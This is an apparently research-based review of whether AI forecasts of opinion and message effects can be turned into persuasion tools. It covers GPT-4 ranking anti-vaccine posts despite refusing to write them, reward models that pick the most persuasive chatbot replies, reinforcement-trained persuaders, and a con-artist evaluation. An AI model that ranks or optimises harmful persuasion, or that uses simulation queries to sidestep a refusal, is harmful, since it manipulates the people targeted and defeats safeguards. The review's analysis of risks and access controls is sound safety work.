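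The preprint also reports weaker results for field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey, and for differences between groups, such as whether a message moves Republicans more than Democrats. Other research is consistent with the finding on group differences. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. The evidence on field experiments is mixed, since the same review cites a study that reached about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics.

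For a campaign, the most informative part of the *Nature* paper may be its second archive, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once against the same outcome, much as a campaign chooses among many messages with the same aim. The correlations were lower in this archive than in the main one, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The main archive mixes experiments on unrelated subjects, so a forecaster can achieve part of its correlation there by recognising which experiments were likely to have large effects, a skill that doesn't help a campaign that has already picked its subject.

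Nearly all the main results also concern answers people gave soon after reading a short text. Kiley and Vaisey found, using repeated interviews, that most changes in Americans' survey answers do not last. A correct forecast of an immediate effect may therefore be of little use for predicting opinion a year later.

A model that is poor at predicting opinion trends may still be useful to a propagandist. Nobody trained GPT-4 to forecast opinion, but it could often tell a more effective message from a less effective one. Its successor, GPT-4o, did worse than a straight-line extrapolation at predicting attitudes to same-sex relations in 2024. Forecasting a trend requires anticipating which messages people will receive over several years, whereas a user who wants to compare messages supplies them to the model.

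### The test with anti-vaccine posts

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether someone could use these forecasts to do harm. GPT-4 refused to write anti-vaccine messages, but it did predict how existing social media posts would affect people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Experiments had already measured those effects, and in the preprint GPT-4's predictions correlated with them at r = 0.49. The five posts it ranked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

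The refusal did little to prevent this use. Anti-vaccine posts are easy to find, so a propagandist hardly needs a model to write more of them. It is harder to find out which ones work, and GPT-4 supplied a rough answer. A filter that looks for requests to produce harmful text would miss the exchange, because the user only asks how a person would answer a survey question after reading a post. A health department might ask the same thing to decide which rumours to rebut first, and the resulting list would be equally useful to someone spreading them. The study therefore calls for safeguards to cover simulation as well as writing, and Bickley likewise suggests protections against using AI to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion.

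The test measured people's intentions to get vaccinated, which only loosely predict their behaviour, so the five posts may have kept fewer people from getting vaccinated than 2.77 points suggests. But the test may also understate what the method can do, because it used an old model and a fixed set of posts that other people had written for their own purposes. The team also runs a public demonstration that uses GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, to forecast treatment effects on American adults, so an amateur can try the method without writing code.

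### Why a ranking is enough

A campaign choosing between messages doesn't need to know how large their effects are. It only needs to choose a good one. Suppose it has n candidates whose true effects are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, and a model's predictions correlate with those effects at r. A message whose prediction lies z standard deviations above the average prediction will, on average, have a true effect r × z × s above the average effect. If the campaign takes the message with the highest prediction, z is on average the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Call that number M(n). The gain over a message chosen at random is then about

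r × s × M(n).

Suppose a campaign has 20 candidate messages whose effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The most persuasive one would beat the average message by 1.87 points on average. If a model's predictions correlate with the actual effects at r = 0.5, the message it ranks highest would beat the average by 0.93 points, and at r = 0.9 by 1.68 points. In an audience of ten million, 0.93 points is 93,000 people.

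| Candidate messages | Expected maximum M(n) | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 pp | 1.05 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 pp | 1.68 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 pp | 2.26 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 pp | 2.92 pp |

The formula does not include the size of the predictions. Doubling every forecast leaves the order of the messages and the correlation unchanged, so GPT-4's tendency to exaggerate effects does not hurt the campaign at this stage. It would matter if the campaign used the forecast to decide whether advertising was worth the money.

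Choosing from more messages can also compensate for a weak predictor. A predictor with r = 0.5 choosing from a thousand messages gains 1.62 pp, almost as much as one with r = 0.9 choosing from twenty. Writing a thousand variants used to take the most work, but a language model can do it in minutes.

The alternative is to test the messages on people, which is expensive when effects are small because it takes many participants. If s is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects and σ is the sampling error in each message's average result, the measured results correlate with the true effects at s/√(s² + σ²). For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split, a correlation of 0.5 takes about 830 people per message, or nearly 17,000 for all twenty. A correlation of 0.9 takes more than 200,000 in total. A model with r = 0.5 therefore gives the campaign as much information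 as an experiment with 17,000 participants, at almost no cost.

The r in the formula should be the correlation between predicted and true effects. The experiments measured effects with sampling error, which tends to lower the observed correlation, so the 0.49 for vaccine posts probably understates how well GPT-4 ranked them. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for simulating research subjects with language models. They report that GPT-4 scored 91% on the main archive after adjusting for measurement error. They describe this as the share of variation predicted, but it may be the adjusted correlation, which would make the share 83%.

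The gain also depends on s, which no predictor can change. If twenty messages all work about equally well, with a standard deviation of 0.2 pp, choosing among them with r = 0.5 gains less than 0.2 pp. The formula gives the average gain over many choices, so the message chosen on any one occasion may still work poorly.

### Prediction without understanding

Bickley accepts that GPT-4 can often rank treatments but doubts that it understands human behaviour. He cites a warning from Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett about "illusions of understanding". A model can produce a useful forecast and a plausible explanation from patterns in text that have little to do with why people respond as they do. Anthis and colleagues describe a related problem, alienness, in which a model's results superficially match people's but come from different mechanisms. In studies of personality tests, for instance, language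 models reproduced the broad patterns but were inaccurate on individual questions, and their personality traits were far more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

This objection weakens the argument about latent capability less than it first appears to. A campaign searching for the most effective message only needs scores that are roughly in the right order, and the model does not have to understand anything to produce them. Suppose a model has picked up from its training text that personal stories tend to move readers more than statistics do. It will rank a new set of stories and statistics fairly well, even though it does not understand why stories work better.

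Understanding matters more in a large search, because the search is more likely to find texts for which the predictor's patterns fail. The highest-scoring message among a thousand candidates may have earned its score by cramming six tearful anecdotes into a paragraph, which real readers would find absurd. The correlations in the published tests come from messages that researchers wrote for ordinary experiments. Nobody knows whether they hold for texts selected for their high scores, so the bottom row of the table deserves the least trust. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) raise a similar concern in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* about models that predict behaviour from numerical representations of text. These models can fail outside the conditions in which researchers tested them, and standard validation does not reveal the flaw.

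Experiments in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) bear directly on whether models respond to what a message argues. Li and Ji kept the simulated audience the same and edited messages about climate change by paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force, or reversing that force. Reversing a message about the scientific consensus lowered the effect GPT-4o-mini predicted on climate beliefs by 4.5 points and on support for climate policy by 3.7 points, so the model was not reacting only to the topic or style.

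Predictions of action made much less sense. Participants in the real experiment could do a tedious task to have up to eight trees planted. When Li and Ji removed the consensus message's persuasive force, its predicted effect on this task rose by 3.5 points, and when they reversed that force, the effect fell by only 1.3. The models seem to have predicted action partly from belief. Belief in climate change and effort on the task correlated at only 0.11 among real participants but at 0.39 in the simulated answers, and at 0.75 when Li and Ji prompted the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. Such a model may therefore help a campaign more with getting people to express an opinion than with getting them to vote.

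### When simulated participants support a causal conclusion

Many researchers check a simulation by comparing its answers with those of real people. Li and Ji showed that passing this check is weak evidence that a simulation predicts treatment effects accurately. Their main data came from 59,508 people in 62 countries, whom the original researchers had randomly assigned to one of 11 climate messages and exercises or to a control group. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated every participant.

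The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as two standard regression methods fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). Their predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Countries with more realistic simulated answers did not reliably have more accurate effect estimates, and the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

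A model can misjudge the level of support and still predict a message's effect correctly, because the effect is the difference between support with the message and support without it. If both estimates are 20 points too high, the errors cancel. If the model is exactly right without the message and 3 points too high with it, both estimates are close, but it will predict a 3-point effect for a message that has none.

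Making the simulated answers more realistic even made the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji gave each model the real answers of six similar people as examples. This brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones for all three models, but it increased the error in the treatment effects in 8 of 9 comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the models to reason from values to behaviour reduced the effect errors in 8 of the 9 comparisons, but someone choosing between prompts on realism alone would usually have picked the wrong one for estimating effects.

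Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, ask when researchers may draw causal conclusions from such simulations. They distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests a stated hypothesis. Showing that a model matched people in one experiment and then trusting it in a related one is reasonable for exploration but not enough for confirmation, because even good agreement in the first experiment cannot rule out a systematic error in the second. They cite a replication of 156 studies by Cui and colleagues, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the original human studies had found none.

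For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a much larger simulated one. In its simplest form, the average answer in each condition is estimated as

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)),

where f is the model's simulated answer. The first term averages this over N simulated participants. The second averages the gap between real answers Y and simulated ones over n real people. If the model overstates support by 6 points in some condition, the second term takes the 6 points off again, within sampling error. Subtracting one condition's estimate from the other's gives a treatment effect that does not inherit the model's bias, as long as the real participants are a random sample of the population in question. Under that assumption, a bad model only makes the method less useful. If its errors vary as much from person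 to person as the answers themselves, the researchers may as well have run an ordinary experiment.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, reach a similar position. They consider simulated participants unreliable as substitutes for people, but show how researchers can use a model's predictions as extra measurements inside a randomised experiment and so get more precise results without losing validity.

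This literature gives good reasons not to publish a finding based on simulated participants alone. It is less reassuring about persuasion, because a campaign can tolerate mistakes that a scientist cannot. A scientist who believes a model's false prediction that a message works adds a false finding to the literature, but a campaign only wastes one advertisement. Li and Ji themselves accept that researchers may use predicted rankings and directions to choose which designs to test on people, which is most of what a campaign would want from the model. The campaign could use simulation to cut a thousand messages to twenty, then run a modest experiment on those. The experiment would weed out many of the ineffective messages and, with calibration, might need fewer participants.

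### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the models in Li and Ji's study were cheap even when they came out. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested models including the much newer GPT-5.2 on one experiment about belief in news, in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw the headlines alone, while others also saw a label giving an AI system's verdict on each, from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". Each model received the headline and any label that a participant saw, along with a short description of that person.

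GPT-5.2 came close to the human results in size as well as direction. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in human ratings that other factors did not explain, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 17% for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Hoq and Weninger also found that, across 63 combinations of headline, label and political affiliation, the rating changes GPT-5.2 predicted correlated with the human ones at 0.86. This suggests that better models may avoid the exaggerated effects seen in earlier studies, although one experiment cannot establish it.

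The gap between models was much smaller for ranking. Gemma 2, an older open model with 9 billion parameters that Hoq and Weninger ran on their own hardware, reached a correlation of 0.85. Part of the ranking was probably easy, since anyone could guess that the label "Inaccurate" lowers a rating and "Accurate" raises it. Still, if small open models can rank messages almost as well as large commercial ones, a company that restricts such queries on its own model will not stop a determined user.

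*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (October 2026) is a broader test. It gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, then compared the forecasts with results that appeared after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were much more accurate than predicting no effect or using the average effect from other papers, and they were better when the plans were longer. The studies being forecast cover a wide range of economic interventions, so the results are limited evidence about messages in particular, but they show that models can forecast both the size of an effect and its rank.

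Developers can also train a model specifically for this purpose. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained open models on them. In studies left out of the training data, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of real answers 36% more closely. This is an improvement in realism, which was a poor guide to treatment effects in Li and Ji's data. But the same kind of data also contains treatment effects, so a developer who wanted to predict persuasion better could train on those.

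Tailoring messages to individuals looks harder than choosing one message for everybody. Some researchers build "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their interviews or past answers. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a recent study found these simulations do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. This finding and GPT-4's weaker results on differences between groups suggest that a propagandist would currently gain more from finding one message that works on the average reader than from writing a different one for each reader.

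All these tests use a text or programme fixed in advance, but in a conversation an AI system chooses each remark in response to what the person has just said. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) looked for studies that assign a system's action and then score forecasts of how people respond to it. Of 113 works on models of social behaviour, only two did so directly, in research on tutoring and human-robot interaction, and none of the 25 papers on language models did. Researchers have barely tested how well a language model can predict the effect of its next remark on the person it is talking to.

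## Using predictors of belief change to build persuaders

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities trained a model to predict how a remark would affect the person hearing it. They then used its predictions to choose what an AI system said to thousands of people, to test whether selecting the messages with the best predicted effect would make the system more persuasive.

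### How the reward model chose replies

The three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant of one of 707 political positions, for example that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if prices rise. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their support for the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, such as dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues report it in percentage points, but an effect of 2 pp means that average support was 2 points higher than in the control group, not that 2% of people changed sides.

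A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o raised support by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. A reward model scores candidate outputs, so that developers can train another model on the scores or pick its best output. Most reward models predict which answer people will like, but this one predicted which answer would change their minds. The researchers cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict, from the text so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply and later ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop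 it from memorising its training data. In later experiments, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

If h is the conversation so far, m a candidate reply and Y the person's final support, the system sends the reply with the highest estimate of

E[Y | h, do(m)].

A reply's predicted effect is the support expected with it minus the support expected without it. The support expected without a reply is the same for every candidate reply, so subtracting it would not change which reply scores highest.

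The training data do not guarantee a good estimate of this quantity. A remark like "I'm glad we agree" mostly occurs in conversations that are already going well, so a reward model could learn to score it highly even if it persuades nobody. Similarly, a model can attribute to advertisements a rise in support that would have happened anyway. The second and third experiments could detect this error because the researchers randomly assigned which participants received replies chosen by the reward model.

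### What the predictor added

The reward model made the biggest difference to two open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. On average, it added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to about 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

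| Change to the persuader | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open Llama models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Imitating successful dialogues, open Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | 7.3 |
| Reward model, frontier models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 (estimated) | 10.6 |

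The result partly addresses the concern that a predictor's forecasts may fail for texts selected for their high scores. With a dozen candidates per turn, the forecasts were accurate enough to increase the effect by about a third. A search over thousands of candidates would be a harder test.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. The small Llama model can run on a laptop, but it did not reach 9 points alone. At every turn, a copy of GPT-4o scored a dozen drafts for it, and the researchers had trained that copy through a commercial OpenAI service. An open model might do the scoring instead, but in this experiment the persuader depended on OpenAI, which could have refused to train the predictor.

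Imitation did much less. The researchers trained the same Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment, and the gain of 0.26 points was too small to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that people's ratings also move for reasons unrelated to what the model said, such as a careless click, so many of the most successful conversations were merely lucky. A predictor can average out this luck, and it also learns from the failures, which imitation discards. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the reward model learned from about six times as many conversations.

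For the most advanced models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. It added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third, which used 20 candidates per turn. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because these models give more consistent replies. If all 12 drafts make the same three points in the same order, picking the best one makes little difference, even with a perfect predictor. The gain could also have been small because the reward model was worse at ranking replies when all of them were fairly good.

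The experiment probably understates what such a predictor can do. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader one strategy per conversation, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values, and it drafted every reply using that strategy. The reward model could therefore choose only among twelve drafts that used the same strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect choosing across strategies to work better.

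But the predictor was only one of several ways to make a model more persuasive. Telling a model to argue with facts increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did for the Llama models, and it needed no training data. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the reward model produced anywhere. When the researchers selected the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy, training and personal information, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

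### Facts, accuracy and personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in the number of claims could explain 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

The reward model also increased the number of claims, by 1.15 per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. This calculation is rough, since the 0.3 comes from comparing strategies, but it suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. The claims may have been more relevant or better timed.

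The reward model's objective did not favour true claims over false ones. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. The share was 2.2 percentage points lower when the reward model chose the replies, a much smaller drop than in some other conditions. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

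The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy may arise because a model prompted to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones.

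This is good news for honest campaigns, but it also means that accuracy rules would do little to limit the power of such systems. If a developer removed every false claim from the most persuasive conversations without replacing them, about 7 of the 22.5 claims would go. At 0.3 points each, the effect would fall from about 16 points to about 14. The remaining persuasion would be harder to call manipulative, but it would still push millions of people in whatever direction the operator chose.

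Personal information helped surprisingly little. For about half of the conversations, the researchers gave the persuader or the reward model facts about the participant, which in the later experiments included age, party and reasons for the initial opinion. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. But every persuader could also adapt to what participants said during the conversation. The result therefore shows only that personal information adds little to several minutes of talking with someone, which means a propagandist without it would be almost as persuasive.

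The participants were paid survey volunteers, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot. The one-month follow-up was part of the first experiment, which ran before the reward model existed, so nobody knows whether the extra points it added last as long as the rest.

### Persuaders trained against simulated listeners

Collecting tens of thousands of conversations with people is slow and expensive, so other researchers train a persuader on a simulated listener, a model that stands in for a person whose beliefs the persuader is trying to change. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The simulated listener serves as the predictor, because the persuader learns from its reactions instead of a person's. If those reactions differ from people's, the persuader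 learns the wrong tactics.

Cheng and You (2025) based the training in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It describes a sender who can't lie but can decide what information a rational receiver will get. For example, a prosecutor might face a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, when 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if the prosecutor revealed nothing, and convict 30 if the prosecutor revealed everything. But the prosecutor could set up an inquiry that flags all 30 guilty defendants along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even while knowing how the inquiry works.

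The trick depends on correctly predicting how much certainty the judge requires. A prosecutor who believed the judge required 60% certainty would flag only 20 innocent people and get 50 convictions. A prosecutor who believed 40% was enough would flag 45, so flagged defendants would be only 40% likely to be guilty and the judge would convict nobody. In this theory, at least, a persuader gets better results by predicting the listener more accurately.

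Cheng and You turned arguments from debate websites and research datasets into a similar game. One language model argues for a claim, and another, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, states its position on the claim before and after. The persuader is rewarded for moving the listener towards the target position. The method has no separately trained predictor, and the listener does not change during training. After training, even a model with 3 billion parameters was about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to listeners based on other models. The persuader was not tested on people; the study's 45 human participants read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had changed its position in a reasonable way.

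A more recent study rewards the persuader for each turn, not only for the final result. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) created simulated listeners with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pushed. The topics ranged from health care to personal relationships. After each turn the researchers took a copy of the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions about whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuasion was effective, and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They then deleted the copy, so the questions did not affect the conversation. For each question they subtracted the probability the listener gave to "no" from the probability it gave to "yes". The average of the three differences, B, runs from −1 to 1, and the persuader's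 reward for turn t is

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

For example, if B rises from −0.6 to 0.2 in one turn, the reward is 0.4. The persuader also receives a final reward that depends mainly on whether the listener accepts the proposal.

The persuader, a model with 4 billion parameters, won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. A version trained without the belief reward reached 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that Liu and colleagues tested without any such training, reached 25.8%. The gain came almost entirely from listeners who would otherwise have remained undecided. It also carried over to listeners the persuader had not encountered before, with acceptance rates of 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All the listeners were language models, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the persuader would work on people.

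In this study, the belief readings came directly from the listener, so the persuader's training did not depend on a prediction that might be wrong. With a human listener, developers would need a predictor to supply the same information, and it would make mistakes. A real predictor used in the same way would therefore probably add less than the difference between 35.8% and 52.5%.

The belief reward also worked only in moderation. When Liu and colleagues doubled its weight, the persuader left listeners just as receptive as before, but it won full acceptance in only 30% of scenarios, and in 19.2% without any reward for the outcome. A persuader that learns to maximise a measure of belief can raise that measure without getting listeners to act.

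The two ways of using a predictor have different consequences for safety. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuader used its reward model at every turn, so cutting off access to that model would have removed the extra persuasiveness. In Liu and colleagues' work, the belief readings influenced the persuader only through its training rewards. After training, the persuader retained what it had learned and took only the conversation as input.

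### Does better prediction make a better persuader?

None of these experiments shows whether getting better at predicting beliefs makes a model better at changing them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, a June 2026 study by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, comes closest because it trains models for both tasks.

The setting is again a court. Cheng and colleagues split the records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and had a language model rate how strongly each one pointed to guilt. They then described different ways of responding to evidence with equations. One of these, from the economist David Grether, can be written with odds:

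odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the equation is Bayes' rule, the standard for rational reasoning. Suppose that guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and a witness gives evidence of strength 4. A rational listener then puts the probability of guilt at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A listener with β = ½ underreacts and arrives at 67%, and one with β = 2 overreacts and arrives at 94%. Other equations describe listeners who stay close to their initial opinion or discount evidence that contradicts it.

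Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to predict the belief that a given equation produces. The models' average error fell by 26.5% on versions of the equations outside the training range. But training sometimes made the models worse at predicting other kinds of listener. A Llama model trained only on Grether's equation became much better at predicting rational listeners, while its error for listeners who resist unwelcome evidence rose from 19 to 26 percentage points.

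They also trained copies of the same three models to persuade GPT-5-mini, which they instructed to respond to evidence according to one of the equations. Some copies trained only with rational listeners, and others with a mixture. The test used a mixture of listeners who began at 50%, so their belief could change by at most 50 points.

| Model | Error in predicting beliefs, before and after training | Belief change, no training | Belief change after practice on rational listeners | Belief change after practice on varied listeners |
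|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 → 17.5 | 28.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.6 → 17.0 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 → 23.2 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 |

The prediction and persuasion figures in each row come from separately trained copies of a model. The copies that learned to predict were never used to persuade anyone, and the persuaders practised on GPT-5-mini, not on the improved predictors. So the study doesn't show that better prediction, on its own, made any model a better persuader.

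It does show that practice on varied listeners usually helps. In a further test with listeners whose parameters came from real court sessions, the Llama and Qwen persuaders again did much better after varied practice, but Mistral did slightly worse. The persuaders may have learned a style of argument that works on almost everyone, rather than how to recognise different listeners and adapt to them. That would explain why varied practice also made Llama and Qwen better at persuading purely rational listeners, even though practice on rational listeners alone should have been the best preparation for that.

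The predictors in this study were also accurate only in the narrow sense that they matched the output of equations, which a person's beliefs may not follow. Cheng and colleagues did test Grether's equation against human decisions by fitting it to the verdicts from 446 court sessions. Given the fitted parameters for ten of these sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% of the real verdicts, compared with 71% when it had only a description of the judge's habits. Two Llama models did slightly worse with the equation than without it. The parameters came from verdicts in the same sessions, so these results don't show that the method can forecast new decisions. Judging a theft in 1800 is also a different task from changing one's mind about immigration.

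Cheng and colleagues ran MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of another. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk when the victim reasoned by Bayes' rule but often succeeded against other kinds of victim. A company checking for dangerous persuasiveness would have concluded that the model was safe if it had tested it only on rational simulated listeners.

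To test whether learning to predict beliefs makes a model more persuasive, researchers could train one copy of a model to forecast people's beliefs and another, for just as long, on an unrelated forecasting task such as predicting the weather. Neither copy would practise persuasion. Both would then try to change the views of randomly assigned participants. If the first copy did better, learning to predict beliefs would have taught it something about changing them. To test opinion forecasting in particular, researchers should train the first copy only on national survey results over time, since training on reactions to individual messages would already be close to training in persuasion.

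### How far the evidence supports the argument

These studies support the later steps of the argument that forecasting can lead to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that combining a model of what changes people's minds with a simple search and a chat window makes an AI system more persuasive to real people. Their reward model only had to be accurate enough to choose among a dozen drafts, and it did not require a theory of psychology.

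These studies don't support the earlier steps, from forecasting public opinion to predicting what a particular message will do. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from conversations in which an AI tried to persuade someone and researchers measured the result. The other persuaders practised directly on listeners. In every case, researchers wanted to build or study a persuader and connected it to a source of information about beliefs for that purpose. None of them started with a model trained only on population trends. A forecaster that has learned from survey percentages how fast acceptance of same-sex relations rises has had no training data on who said what to whom and how it changed the listener's mind.

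A well-funded propagandist could also afford to collect such records, and so would not need to misuse someone else's forecaster. At the $20 an hour that *Risks from AI persuasion* assumes, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000. A forecaster that could already score messages would be more useful to people who can't afford that, or who don't want thousands of participants to see what they are planning.

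The choice of training data therefore matters for developers who want to use forecasts as value targets. Records of individual persuasion might help a forecaster predict turning points, but Hackenburg and colleagues used such records to build a reward model for persuasion. Developers who add them should assume that the forecaster can rank messages by persuasiveness, test whether it can, and control access accordingly.

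Misuse of this kind would also leave a recognizable pattern of requests. A persuader that compares 12 drafts at each of seven turns sends the predictor 84 requests per conversation, in batches that differ only in the last message. A government office forecasting support for a policy in 2040 has no reason to send requests like these. An operator could therefore limit how many versions of the same message a customer may score, with little effect on legitimate forecasting. But this limit would not stop a persuader that has already finished its training.

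## Persuading without being able to predict

Campaigners persuaded voters long before anyone could forecast the effect of a message. For the most part, the people and machines that persuade best aren't good forecasters, which suggests that skill at persuasion doesn't depend on skill at prediction.

### Advertisements that nobody can rank in advance

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment that 51 Democratic and left-leaning American campaigns ran on Swayable, a commercial testing platform, during two election cycles. The 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. Some respondents watched a campaign's advertisement and others watched a placebo, and in most experiments they then reported how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful results,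 so the averages should not overstate the advertisements' effects.

The last column below gives r × s × M(n) for a campaign that picks one of 20 advertisements using a predictor whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects.

| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects | Gain from the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.27 pp | 1.42 pp | 1.33 pp |
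| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 pp | 0.47 pp | 0.44 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 pp | 0.34 pp | 0.32 pp |

The average advertisement worked, at least for a few minutes, but advertisement makers could not have known which ones would work best. Research assistants rated each advertisement on features that academics and consultants consider important, such as negative tone, new facts about a candidate, testimonials, and appeals to anger or enthusiasm. Hewitt and colleagues had 39 opportunities to find a feature that predicted larger effects consistently from one kind of race to another, and they found one. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no consistent effect on vote choice, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

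Within a single set of races, the advertisements' main features together explained up to 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, which would be useful for prediction if it held in the next election. But it describes advertisements whose effects the researchers had already measured, and features associated with larger effects in 2018 were not in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns should run experiments instead of relying on theories, and their simulations suggest spending more than a tenth of the media budget on those experiments.

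Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. These practitioners did barely better than chance. Members of the public did just as well, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

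*Politicizing mask-wearing* provides some evidence on the other side. In that study, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. Their forecasts correlated with the measured effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. With seven messages on one subject, this was a much narrower test than the one with 172 messages on 21 subjects.

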